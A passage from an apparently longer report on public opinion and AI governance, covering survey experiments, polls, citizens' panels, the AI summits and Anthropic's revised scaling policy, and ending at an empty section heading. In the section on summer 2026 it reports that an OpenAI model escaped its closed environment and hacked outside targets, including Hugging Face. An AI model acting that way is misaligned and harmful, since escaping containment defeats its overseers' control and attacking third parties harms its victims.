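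In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether shorter AI timelines make people more concerned about job loss, using a sample of 2,440 American adults. Three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI" to cause job losses, and each group saw a different date, either 2026, 2030 or 2060. The texts described machines that could replace many kinds of worker, from software engineers to nurses. A control group got no date. According to the abstract of UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), shorter timelines generally did not increase concern about job loss. Nor did they increase support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. Taken together, the three groups that read a forecast were more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group, but they wanted the same policies.

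News accounts made this more confusing. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) first says that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, then says that only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry. ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears* reports that the 2060 forecast caused more worry than the 2026 one, and that the researchers suspect people found the later date more believable. The study's abstract doesn't single out any year.

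To claim that the 2060 date worried people more than the 2026 date, a researcher has to compare those two groups with each other. It isn't enough that the 2060 group differs significantly from the control group and the 2026 group doesn't, because the two groups could have given nearly identical answers, one just above the threshold for significance and the other just below it. The finding to rely on is in the abstract, which reports that being told about the threat mattered a little and the date hardly at all.

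This is evidence against the idea that a frightening date alone can panic the public. Dates may still affect investors or ministers, who have money to commit and rivals to watch. Menon and Zhang also didn't vary the forecasters' credibility, so a reader who was unmoved by an unnamed expert's date might have reacted differently to a source they trusted.

### The children of 2100

Longtermists ask people to think about those who will be alive far in the future. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) tried a mild version of this in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*. They surveyed 1,028 elected officials from American counties, towns and townships, 524 in 2022 and 504 in 2023. They told a random selection to think about children born in their community today, some of whom might be alive in 2100. They then asked all the officials whether AI would have a positive or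 negative effect on the United States between now and 2100.

The prompt moved the average answer 0.12 points towards the positive end of a scale from −2 to 2. The P value was 0.127 and the plausible range ran from −0.03 to 0.27, so the prompt may have had no effect. There was no sign that it frightened the officials, but the test was weak. The prompt didn't mention any danger, and because the question itself referred to 2100, the officials who hadn't read the prompt were also thinking about the distant future.

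The difference between the two years was much larger than the effect of any short text in these experiments. In 2022, 37% of the officials expected AI's effect by 2100 to be positive and 35% expected it to be negative. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, 22% expected it to be positive and 55% negative. The change coincided with a year of news about real AI systems, but the comparison is between separate samples rather than randomised groups, so something other than AI could have contributed.

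### Worry and policy come apart

In Menon and Zhang's experiment, people became more concerned but kept the same policy preferences. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia found almost the reverse in a preregistered online experiment with 1,041 British adults of working age (*Rage Against the Machine?*, 2024). Participants assigned to use generative AI felt no more at risk than the others and liked the technology better, but they were more supportive of progressive social policy.

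Both experiments are about work rather than extinction, but they undermine an assumption that critics and defenders of risk stories tend to share. Critics fear, and defenders hope, that a story will change what people worry about and that policy will follow. If worry can rise without changing the policies people want, and those policies can change without a rise in worry, then an experiment that measures only worry can't settle either side's prediction about policy.

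### Messages in competition

People who campaign for AI regulation need to know which warnings work. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four messages picked at random and chose the most and least compelling. Each participant therefore saw each message about three times on average, alongside different messages each time.

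Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall. The abstract describes it as the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but it came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

When people had to choose, they mostly preferred warnings about their own work and families, which is not what we would expect if talk of extinction crowded everything else out of their minds. But the method can only rank messages against one another, so a message that always came last might still have moved people compared with no message. Hoes and Gilardi's comparison with a control group suggests that stories about existential risk do have some effect.

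Three messages are also a small sample of a theme. One message about mental health, in which a speaker describes an AI therapist that made them doubt what was real, scored so badly that it pulled down the theme's average. Without it, the theme's score would have been about zero, meaning people chose the remaining messages as best and worst about equally often. A different set of messages about extinction might have done better or worse.

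Trippenbach and colleagues work for organisations concerned with AI policy and public campaigns, and they want to mobilise the public behind rules for AI. They believe that the risk of extinction is real, and say that early warnings of it moved them to act. The finding that most people respond differently must have been unwelcome to them, which makes it a little more believable. But before presenting the test, they argue from psychology that extinction is a poor subject for campaigns, so the result also supports the strategy they were recommending.

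It is also uncertain whether the winning messages would mobilise anyone. Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know what would make people sign a petition or contact a representative, but they only had participants pick the messages they found compelling. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected their own prospects with politics, and many saw retraining as their own responsibility.

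Trippenbach and colleagues want to use concern about jobs and children to create demand for measures against AI's risks, including the catastrophic ones. This strategy complicates the distraction claim, because under it attention to present harms would help the people who fear extinction. An ethics researcher might welcome the allies and still ask whether the resulting laws would help workers and children or only require tests for dangerous capabilities. The message test can't answer that, because its participants didn't choose between laws.

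### Rules from governments or from firms

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, did ask people to choose between kinds of rules. Their experiment bears on the authority claim because it shows whether people want companies to be in charge. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, whereas all the participants in the experiments above lived in the United States or Britain.

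The researchers used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between pairs of invented proposals whose features vary at random. Each proposal prioritized either safety or innovation, gave authority to either governments or technology firms, and worked either nationally or internationally. Because the features varied independently, the researchers could estimate how much each one changed a proposal's chance of being chosen. Participants compared proposals for AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare, after reading a balanced account of the benefits and risks in each.

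Safety had the largest effect. People chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than proposals that put innovation first, roughly 56% to 44%. They preferred government rules to firms' rules only slightly, by around 51.5% to 48.5%.

That average combines countries with different preferences. People in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States preferred government authority. Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation by firms, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people are more open to private rules where the state is less equipped to govern complex technology. Preferences also depended on where AI was used, with a clear preference for government authority in policing and warfare but not in the workplace.

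In three of the four poorer countries in the study, people showed no preference for putting governments in charge of technology firms. This complicates a simple version of the authority claim, in which the public wants democratic control and companies take it away. People in those countries may distrust their governments more than they trust the firms. The study also offered a choice only between governments and firms, leaving out the affected communities that DAIR would put in charge.

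Highly educated, high-income respondents in professional or managerial jobs cared less about safety relative to innovation than other respondents did, and more strongly preferred government authority. If such people also write most policy, they may give safety less weight than the public would. This fits the critics' complaint that decision-makers are unrepresentative, although the elite here wants less emphasis on safety rather than more.

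People who saw AI as risky had a stronger preference for safety. Participants were randomly assigned only the proposals they saw, not their perceptions of risk, so this correlation doesn't show that frightening people would make them demand safer AI. People who are cautious by temperament might both see more risk and prefer safety, whatever they had read.

### After the summer of 2026

All this fieldwork took place between 2022 and 2025, when most people knew the idea of a machine escaping human control from films. In the summer of 2026 it emerged that an OpenAI model had escaped its closed environment and hacked outside targets, including the AI company Hugging Face, so stories about uncontrolled AI could now be based on a real event.

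There is a hint that hearing about the Hugging Face incident changed how people respond to warnings of AI catastrophe. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August. Participants turned a dial as they listened to show how they felt about each part of a message. The July script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. The August script replaced the executives' warnings with an account of the Hugging Face incident, which most participants hadn't heard about. Many were horrified, and catastrophic risks no longer seemed far-fetched to them.

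This is weak evidence. Different people attended the two rounds, and they weren't randomly assigned to a script. Engagious also changed other parts of the script, replacing an argument that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising, and openly acknowledging that the danger sounds like science fiction. Focus groups are also small, and people in them influence one another. The purpose of the research was to find a persuasive case for safety rules, so everyone hoped for a script that worked better.

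Even so, the direction is plausible and fits the shift among local officials after ChatGPT appeared. It also suggests why the earlier experiments' results may not hold today. Hoes and Gilardi found in 2024 that people's answers about existential risks and immediate risks formed two separate clusters. A break-in by an AI system involves both kinds of risk, since it is a crime with present victims and a small example of losing control. If people now see the two as more closely connected, a story about one may raise concern about the other more than it did in 2024. Talk of catastrophe could also crowd out other subjects more than before, because a vivid event is harder to dismiss than a warning.

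A new experiment could separate these possibilities by randomly assigning people to read a script with or without the Hugging Face story, then asking them weeks later to divide a fixed budget between different harms. The July focus groups give one reason to expect only a modest effect on policy. Participants supported all six measures that Engagious tested, whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. These included government testing of AI systems, compulsory incident reporting and an emergency "kill switch".

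## What wider publics say when they are asked

Polls can show whether the public shares the priorities of the people who forecast AI's future, which bears on the values claim. They can also show whom people would trust to make decisions about AI, which bears on the authority claim. But pollsters mostly collect quick answers to questions the respondents didn't choose, so a change of wording can change the result a great deal. A few organisers have instead given people information and time before asking what they think.

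### Experts and everyone else

In August 2024 the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation, surveyed 5,410 American adults from a panel it recruits by randomly selecting home addresses. Between August and October it also surveyed 1,013 AI experts living in the United States, whom it found among the authors and speakers at 21 conferences on subjects ranging from technical research to business, policy and ethics. The table draws on the report by McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, and on one of its chapters, Pew Research Center's *Public and expert predictions for AI’s next 20 years*.

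| | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the country over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| AI will have a negative effect | 15% | 35% |
| AI is likely to cause major harm to humans | 20% | 35% |
| AI is unlikely to cause major harm to humans | 46% | 18% |
| Highly concerned about job loss | 25% | 56% |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information | 70% | 66% |
| Highly concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |
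| More worried that regulation will be too weak than too strong | 56% | About 60% |

The experts were much more optimistic about AI than the public, which doesn't fit the claim that AI specialists press their own fears on everyone else. Those who warn of extinction may still be a narrow group, but most of their profession expects AI to do good. Pew's question about "major harm to humans" also covers far more than extinction, since someone who answered yes might have been thinking of mass unemployment or automated weapons.

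Some of the gap reflects who the experts were. Among them, 63% of men but only 36% of women expected a positive effect. Since the overall figure was 56%, about 26% of the experts must have been women (0.74 × 63 + 0.26 × 36 ≈ 56). If half had been women, the overall figure would have been about 50%, still almost three times the public's 17%. Self-interest may explain more of the gap, since 76% of the experts thought AI would benefit them personally, compared with 24% of the public.

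The experts also gave the authorship claim some support. Three-quarters told Pew Research Center that the people who design AI take men's views into account at least somewhat well, while 44% said so about women's views. The figure was 73% for the views of White adults and 27% for those of Black adults. Among female experts, 27% said that designers take women's views into account, compared with 50% of male experts. These answers are about the design of AI systems rather than forecasts, but they show that some experts share the critics' view that the field listens to some people more than others.

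### Who asked whom

Several organisations have polled Americans since then, and some had a stake in the answers. Anthropic, which sells AI systems, described the first wave of a planned series of polls (Anthropic, 2026), with fieldwork by the polling company YouGov. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, published *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). The AI Policy Institute published *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). It calls its research independent, but the title strongly suggests that it hoped to find majority support for AI safety.

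Two US polls came from organisations with no obvious stake. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a later Pew survey, and the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center released *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*. Three sociologists at Umeå University asked Swedes what they expected from AI and when (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025, *When Will AI Transform Society?*).

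| Poll | Sample | What people feared or expected | Whom they trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over, November–December 2025 | Job loss 64%, losing the ability to think for oneself 56%, misinformation 52% | Independent experts 43%, federal government 20%, AI companies 15% |
| Future of Life Institute | 2,000 US adults, September–October 2025 | Extinction or enfeeblement, and concentrated power, as reasons not to develop advanced AI | International scientific organisations, just ahead of national agencies |
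| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 1,330 US adult citizens, February–March 2026 | 42% expected a negative effect on the country, and 41% of workers worried about losing their job or hours | No ranking, but 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI |
| Gottfried and colleagues | 5,119 US adults, February 2026 | 71% expected their personal information to become less secure | 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI, and about 60% in companies to be responsible |
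| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely US voters, June 2026 | 56% were more concerned than excited | Government-led standards over company-led ones, 62% to 24% |
| Fors Connolly and colleagues | 1,026 Swedish adults, June–October 2024 | 41% expected mass unemployment, 39% serious damage to democracy and 34% uncontrollable superintelligence | Not asked |

All of this fieldwork came before the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, so these polls can't show how the public reacted to it.

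### Jobs, power and extinction

These findings give a good deal of support to critics who claim that ordinary people have other priorities. Of the 20 possible harms Anthropic listed, job loss came first in every state, and people mentioned criminal use, surveillance and terrorism more often than AI "going rogue". *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Ali and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey from two years earlier in which Americans worried most about misinformation. Pew's figures suggest that the fear for jobs is growing. In June 2026, 71% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 64% two years before (TechSpot, 2026).

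Anthropic defined "worried" broadly, though, counting everyone who chose at least "somewhat worried", the second-lowest point on a five-point scale. For 17 of the 20 harms, most participants weren't worried even by that standard, although at least a quarter had some concern about each one.

The Future of Life Institute got a very different ranking by asking people to rate reasons not to develop advanced AI. Human extinction or enfeeblement came out near the top. Anthropic asked about AI in general, most of which already exists, while the institute asked about systems that don't. A call centre worker might reasonably name her job as her main worry about AI, and extinction as the best reason not to build a machine far smarter than people. Quoting only one of these rankings can make the public sound indifferent to extinction or preoccupied with it.

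The institute also cites a March 2025 YouGov poll in which 74% of American adults were concerned that AI could concentrate power in technology companies and 37% that it could end the human race. The critics' main fear was twice as common in this poll as the fear of extinction, but 37% is far too large a share for the fear of extinction to be confined to one intellectual movement.

People don't seem to divide neatly into those who fear present harms and those who fear future ones. Fors Connolly and colleagues statistically sorted Swedish respondents into three groups by their pattern of answers. In the largest group, with 47% of respondents, only 21% expected mass unemployment and 11% expected uncontrollable superintelligence. In the next largest, with 42%, the figures were 70% and 65%. The remaining 11% doubted that AI would change much for better or worse. Swedes who expected mass unemployment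 therefore tended to expect uncontrollable superintelligence as well, which fits the experiments better than the idea that worrying about one risk leaves people less worried about another.

It is also unclear how much the warnings of the past three years have changed people's minds. Pew Research Center has regularly asked Americans whether the growing use of AI makes them more concerned or more excited. Its *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* shows that the "more concerned" share rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, the year after ChatGPT came out, and was 52% again in June 2026. If later warnings had frightened large numbers of people, that share should have kept rising.

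### Whether to build it

The public and the AI companies disagree most clearly over speed. In February 2026, 63% of Americans told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly, and 2% said too slowly. Respondents could also answer "about the right pace" or "not sure". But people who answered "too quickly" could want anything from better labels on AI images to a worldwide halt.

Pollsters who ask about a halt get answers that depend heavily on the alternative, as the next table shows.

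| What people supported | Alternative or format | Support |
|---|---|---|
| No AI smarter than humans until companies can demonstrate control (AI Policy Institute) | Agree or disagree | 82% |
| An immediate pause on advanced AI until someone proves it safe (Future of Life Institute) | A single proposal | 64% |
| A temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's (AI Policy Institute) | No regulation | 63% |
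| Responsible development, even if countries such as China take the lead (Dupont and colleagues) | Staying at the technological frontier | 35% |
| Slowing AI development for safety (Anthropic) | One of up to three choices from a list | 27% |
| A temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's (AI Policy Institute) | Mandatory safety standards | 21% |

The AI Policy Institute's three figures come from a single survey, so neither the date nor the sample can explain why they range from 21% to 82%. The figures are consistent with most voters liking mandatory standards best, a ban second and no regulation least, and so choosing a ban only when mandatory standards aren't an option. A campaigner could truthfully report that 63% of voters chose a ban and still mislead readers into thinking it was most voters' first choice.

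Conditions such as "until proven safe" also attract people who want different things. The Future of Life Institute found that 64% wanted superhuman AI either never built or not built until experts agree that it is safe and controllable. For "expert-level" AI, 17% said never and 40% said not until it is proven safe. So about 70% of those who objected (40 ÷ 57) would accept such a system if it were proven safe. They might disagree about what counts as proof, and an AI company could claim to have provided it.

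Some of the AI Policy Institute's wording makes agreement easy. People tend to agree with statements pollsters read to them, and few would oppose an "off switch". One item combined two claims, that the risk of losing control is serious and that Congress should make sure it is addressed, so respondents who accepted only one had no way to say so. The forced-choice questions also paired standards with a promise to prevent bioweapons and loss of human control, while the option of no regulation put all responsibility for illegal acts on users.

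The sample may matter too. The institute used an online panel that people choose to join, and found that concern rose with age, from 41% among voters under 35 to 73% among those over 64. Gottfried and colleagues found more pessimism among the young, with 48% of adults under 30 expecting AI to have a negative effect on society, compared with 37% of those aged 50 or over. The two surveys asked different questions, but where their results conflict, Pew's random recruitment is a reason to trust its figures more. Anthropic's huge sample doesn't solve this problem, because adding more members of the same online panel doesn't correct for people who never join one.

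Sponsorship seems to have affected the size of the majorities in these polls more than their direction. In Annenberg's poll, which offered three plain options, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI and 8% said too much. Anthropic, whose business would be subject to much of the regulation, found that 71% wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI. The campaigners' polls exaggerate how firmly people want a halt, but these other two polls also found demand for tighter control.

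The share of Americans who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, according to Pew, but concern about AI did not fall. Critics of alarm have sometimes predicted that familiarity will calm people down. Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, hoped in his foreword to the report by Dupont and colleagues that support would follow as more Americans used AI and saw that their worst fears had not come true. In Anthropic's survey, people who used AI every day at work and at home worried less than others and were less keen to slow its development, but 74% of them wanted the government involved, slightly more than the public as a whole.

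Race rhetoric has a stronger effect. When Dupont and colleagues asked people to choose between staying at the frontier and developing AI responsibly while China or another country took the lead, 43% chose the frontier and 35% chose responsible development. Yet only 23% in the same survey thought that trying to create superintelligence was a good idea. People may want their country to lead in AI without wanting anyone to build superintelligence, and politicians can cite either result to support their own position.

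### Whom people would trust

Companies come last or nearly last whenever pollsters ask Americans who should decide. This supports the authority claim, at least in the sense that the companies setting the course of AI lack public consent. But the public has little faith in government either. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, told the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that people reject both, and asked, "Who's supposed to do it then?"

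Answers to questions about AI policy partly reflect people's opinions of the president. In 2024, under a Democratic president, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI. By February 2026, under a Republican president, Democrats had become the more sceptical party. People can also want the government to regulate AI even if they expect it to write the rules badly.

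When people are asked who should make decisions about AI, scientists do best. In Anthropic's survey, 43% trusted independent experts to make these decisions, about twice as many as trusted any level of government. The Future of Life Institute found that around half favoured scientific organisations, either international or independent. This is awkward for critics who object to rule by experts, because many members of the public would apparently welcome it. It is also awkward for safety researchers funded by an AI company or a large campaigning donor, since people may not regard them as independent. Experts' own confidence in the companies varies with where they work. McClain and colleagues found that 60% of experts at universities had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those in business.

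These polls mostly had people choose among institutions. They provide much less evidence about whether people want a direct part in decisions, although 55% of Americans told Pew in 2024 that they wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives.

### Outside the United States

Americans are about 4% of humanity, and their expectations about AI differ even from those of Swedes. The Future of Life Institute found that 49% of Americans expected superhuman AI within five years. In Sweden, 3% expected uncontrollable superintelligence within five years, and 5% expected machines that could do every job as well as people. Two-thirds or more of Swedes thought these things would never happen.

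National temperament is only one possible explanation. The Swedish survey took place a year earlier, and it asked people whether something would happen before asking when, which made "never" an easy answer. It also asked about superintelligence "beyond human control", and a person could expect superhuman AI without expecting to lose control of it. More Swedes expected uncontrollable superintelligence (34%) than machines that could do all jobs (28%), even though a machine that can outwit humanity should be able to do most people's work. Fors Connolly and colleagues point out that researchers also gave much later dates when AI Impacts asked about occupations instead of tasks. Only a quarter of the people invited to the Swedish survey took part, so other Swedes may hold different views.

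Opinion varies even more across poorer countries. In spring 2025 Pew polled 25 countries, including Argentina, Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa. About half of adults in the United States, Italy and Brazil were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 16% in South Korea. Income clearly doesn't determine the answer, since Brazilians were about as concerned as Americans and far more concerned than South Koreans. About half of Americans had heard a lot about AI, compared with only 14% of Indians and 12% of Kenyans. A low level of concern in Kenya could therefore reflect either hope or unfamiliarity with AI.

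Trust in government varied between countries even more than fear of AI did. In the same survey, 89% of Indians trusted their own government to regulate AI well, compared with 22% of Greeks. A proposal to leave AI to national governments would sound reassuring in India and alarming in Greece. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, Indians had no clear preference between governments and firms, so people who trust the state aren't always hostile to companies.

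China was not part of Pew's survey. In 2024, the polling company Ipsos asked people in 32 countries whether AI products had more benefits than drawbacks. In China 83% said yes, compared with 39% in the United States. Ipsos surveys people online, and its samples in China and several poorer countries are more urban and better educated than the general population. People in China may also be cautious about criticising a technology that their government promotes. These factors probably don't explain the whole 44-point gap.

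These international questions are about AI products and daily life, not superintelligence, so the answers can't show whether Nigerians or Indonesians would accept a risk of extinction in exchange for faster growth. But they do undermine claims about what humanity wants that are based on American polls, whether the claim is that people want a halt or that they only care about their jobs.

### Giving people time to think

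Many people answer polls about AI without having thought much about it. In 2024, 44% of Americans told Dupont and colleagues that they hadn't known leading laboratories were trying to create superintelligence. Deliberation is a way to find out what people think once they know more. Organisers usually choose a small group by lottery, balanced to resemble the population. The members hear from experts who disagree, question them and argue with one another before making recommendations. Cremer and Kemp want citizens' assemblies of this kind for policies on existential risk.

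One well-known trial, Collective Constitutional AI, involved less discussion than that. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to help write a "constitution", the list of principles Anthropic uses to train a chatbot's behaviour. They chose people who roughly matched the adult population in age, gender, income and region. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on statements and add their own but can't reply to each other's.

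Anthropic turned the statements with the broadest support into a constitution and found that about half of it overlapped in substance with the one its staff had written. The public version put more weight on impartiality and making AI accessible. Anthropic then trained one experimental model on each constitution. The two models performed about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the one trained on the public constitution showed less social bias.

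The exercise changed one decision that outsiders can identify. In 2024 Anthropic added a principle on respect for disability rights, taken from this work, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. That is more than most consultations achieve, but Anthropic asked participants only how a chatbot should behave, not whether the company should train more powerful models or how much risk it could take with other people's lives.

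The People's Panel on AI came closer to full deliberation. The campaign group Connected by Data set it up in November 2023, while governments met at Bletchley Park for the AI Safety Summit. Eleven people from across England, chosen by lottery to reflect a mix of backgrounds, attended public events held alongside the summit, questioned experts and discussed what they heard. They called for a global AI governance body that would include citizens as well as experts and governments, for training to help workers adapt, and for a continuing national conversation about AI.

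The panel recommended both international control and help for workers, concerns that the professional debate often separates. But eleven people can't represent England statistically, and the governments at the summit had no duty to answer them. Nothing in the summit's outcome can be confidently traced to the panel. Both trials also took place in rich, English-speaking countries. The Collective Intelligence Project has since started Global Dialogues, which gather views from people in dozens of countries, though mostly online.

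### Writing futures together

Polls and panels usually ask people to react to futures that someone else has imagined. Participatory scenario methods let them write the futures. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge recommends one called ParEvo, which CSER describes as a narrative tool for groups exploring different possible futures. Rick Davies, who developed it, modelled it on evolution, with stories in place of organisms:

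1. A facilitator writes an opening paragraph, for example about a city that lets an AI system run its welfare office.
2. Each participant adds a paragraph about what happens next. One might write that the system catches fraud, and another that it cuts off families by mistake.
3. Everyone reads all the new paragraphs, without knowing who wrote them, and chooses any one of the stories to continue.
4. The group repeats this for several rounds. Stories that several people continue split into branches, and stories that nobody continues die out.
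5. Participants compare the finished stories, judging for instance which are most likely and which most desirable.

Participants don't have to agree on a single story, so a minority can keep developing its own future as long as one person wants to continue it. The facilitator can also see who built on whose ideas and which possibilities the group abandoned. But people continue a story because it interests them, which is little evidence of how likely it is, and they may drop a dull but probable future in the second round.

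Beard, Cooke and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Futures for the Science of Global Risk*, applied the method to their own field. Global risk researchers often recommend such techniques to others, but Beard and colleagues believed this was the first time these researchers had used them to imagine their own community's possible futures. Conflict and reconciliation within the field was one of the main themes of the analysis. As a result of the exercise, they recommended ways to resolve disputes, and more thought about what the field is trying to achieve and how to tell whether it is succeeding.

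That is useful self-criticism, but the exercise was for people connected to one research community. It could widen the range of futures they considered without including anyone whose life was very different from theirs. It matters who writes the opening paragraph, because data labellers in Nairobi or pensioners in Leeds could follow the same five steps but would probably start from a different one.

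### Too little expertise, or too little power

Sceptics' objection that the public doesn't know enough to judge advanced AI is a good reason to leave AGI dates to forecasters, but not to keep citizens from judging which risks are acceptable. Juries decide cases involving DNA or accounting evidence by listening to experts from both sides, without running the tests themselves. The harder problem is choosing the experts. A panel that heard only from people who expect superintelligence by 2030, or only from people who think it impossible, would reflect its organisers' opinion, even if its members were well informed.

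Critics of participation worry more that organisers will use people for show. A company can invite the public to discuss how a chatbot should behave, announce that it has listened, and carry on with its plans. This objection applies at least partly to both trials. Anthropic chose the question and controlled what it did with the answers, while the People's Panel chose many of its own priorities but had no power over anyone.

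Defenders of these panels can argue that a small influence is better than none, and that a public record of what people wanted makes them harder to ignore later, but this is true only if someone has to respond. Before a panel meets, its sponsor could say which decision is still open, let members add questions, and promise either to adopt each recommendation or to publish its reasons for refusing. If the sponsor can't name an open decision, it doesn't need a panel, and a survey would waste less of people's time.

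## Who decided when forecasts reached governments and companies

The authority claim is about who makes decisions, so the best evidence for or against it comes from decisions people have already made. Three cases from 2023 to 2026 are fairly well documented publicly: a series of international summits, a change in Anthropic's safety policy, and an argument over whether to slow AI development. For each, we can ask which forecast people invoked, who took part, who gained or lost authority, and what else could explain the outcome.

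### Four summits

In a speech a week before the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, quoted the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. He said that in the most extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely, and that Britain would not rush to regulate it.

Representatives of 28 countries and the European Union attended the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, including China, India, Brazil, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. In a joint declaration, they warned that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, and they also mentioned bias and privacy. The agenda was less balanced than the declaration and leaned heavily towards existential risk. On the second day, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met a smaller group to discuss safety testing. His statement afterwards listed ten governments, none of them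 from Africa or Latin America, along with the EU and the main AI companies. The companies agreed to let governments test their most capable models before release, but no law obliged them to.

More than 100 organisations and individuals, including Britain's Trades Union Congress, complained in an open letter that the summit marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI and favoured a few large companies. The government had invited some of the industry's critics, such as AI Now, but AI Now did not set the agenda.

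Governments and scientists also gained authority. Britain set up an AI Safety Institute to test models, and Yoshua Bengio took charge of an international scientific report on the risks. But each company still decided whether to release a model, whatever the tests found. At the next summit, in Seoul, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds that they would set themselves.

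| Summit | Hosts | Main theme | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Britain | Safety of the most capable models | Voluntary testing by governments |
| Seoul, May 2024 | South Korea and Britain | Safety, innovation and inclusion | Voluntary promises from 16 companies |
| Paris, February 2025 | France and India | Investment, work and AI in the public interest | A declaration that the United States and Britain refused to sign |
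| Delhi, February 2026 | India | AI's effects on people, the planet and progress | A voluntary declaration that the United States did sign |

Catastrophe took up less of the agenda at each summit, even though AI became far more capable over these years and forecasts of AGI mostly moved earlier. The hosts' interests explain the change better than the forecasts do. Sunak wanted Britain to lead on AI safety, France wanted investment, and India wanted poorer countries to have a share in the technology. In Paris, Vice President Vance warned about too much regulation. Dario Amodei, who heads a leading AI company and is one of the people most worried about AI, did not get the agenda he wanted and called the summit a missed opportunity.

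The shift away from catastrophic risk didn't always help people concerned with present harms. Days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, warned at the Delhi summit that a handful of countries and a few billionaires should not decide the future of AI. His objection was about who decides, and it applied whether the billionaires promised abundance or warned of doom. He asked for a $3 billion fund to help poorer countries build their own skills, data and computing power. Delhi was the first of the four summits to be held in the Global South, and it gave poorer countries' concerns more room than Bletchley had. But Sam Altman, Amodei and Google's Sundar Pichai all spoke there, and the companies remained as free as before to decide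 what to build.

### A promise that depended on rivals

In 2023 Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied its safeguards to what its models could do. For example, if a model became able to give serious help to someone making a biological weapon, the company had to have matching protections in place or stop. Whether it had to stop depended mainly on its own model and safeguards, though the policy allowed exceptions if another developer went ahead recklessly.

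Anthropic rewrote its AI safety policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause development if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change was based on a forecast that if Anthropic stopped, less careful companies would carry on and the world might end up less safe. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that it made little sense for Anthropic alone to keep such a commitment while competitors were racing ahead.

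This is the racing game again, with a belief about rivals moved from the exceptions into the main rule. The old rule required a company to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, and the new one required it only if the company was also clearly ahead. Suppose three companies with equally dangerous models and inadequate safeguards have all adopted the new rule, and a "significant" lead means six months. If the leader is only two months ahead, none of them has to pause, even if all of them would prefer a world in which everyone did. The duty to pause therefore disappears when the race is closest, which is also when companies have most reason to cut corners.

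Kaplan's argument has some merit, since a lone pause may achieve little if others catch up within weeks. But it shifts the question from mainly Anthropic's own safeguards to other companies' unreleased models, which outsiders can't see and Anthropic can't see very well. A company that wants to keep going can nearly always find some reason to think a rival is close behind.

The people involved in Anthropic's decision to withdraw its promise to pause were mostly its own, and its policy gave the board the final say. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, read an early draft, but no official or member of the public had a vote. Anthropic could withdraw the promise because it had made it voluntarily and no government had required it to pause.

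Anthropic had other reasons to change the policy. It was competing for customers and investors, Congress had not passed a comparable rule for the company's rivals, and testers had found it hard to say when a model crossed a danger threshold. Kaplan denied that the company was giving in to commercial pressure. The belief about rivals may have been the real reason, or it may have been an acceptable way to describe the other reasons. To find out which, we would need a model that the old policy would have stopped and the new one let through.

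A company's policy is also an imperfect guide to what it does. According to its own *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks in August 2026, even though competitors were close.

### Employees ask for a brake

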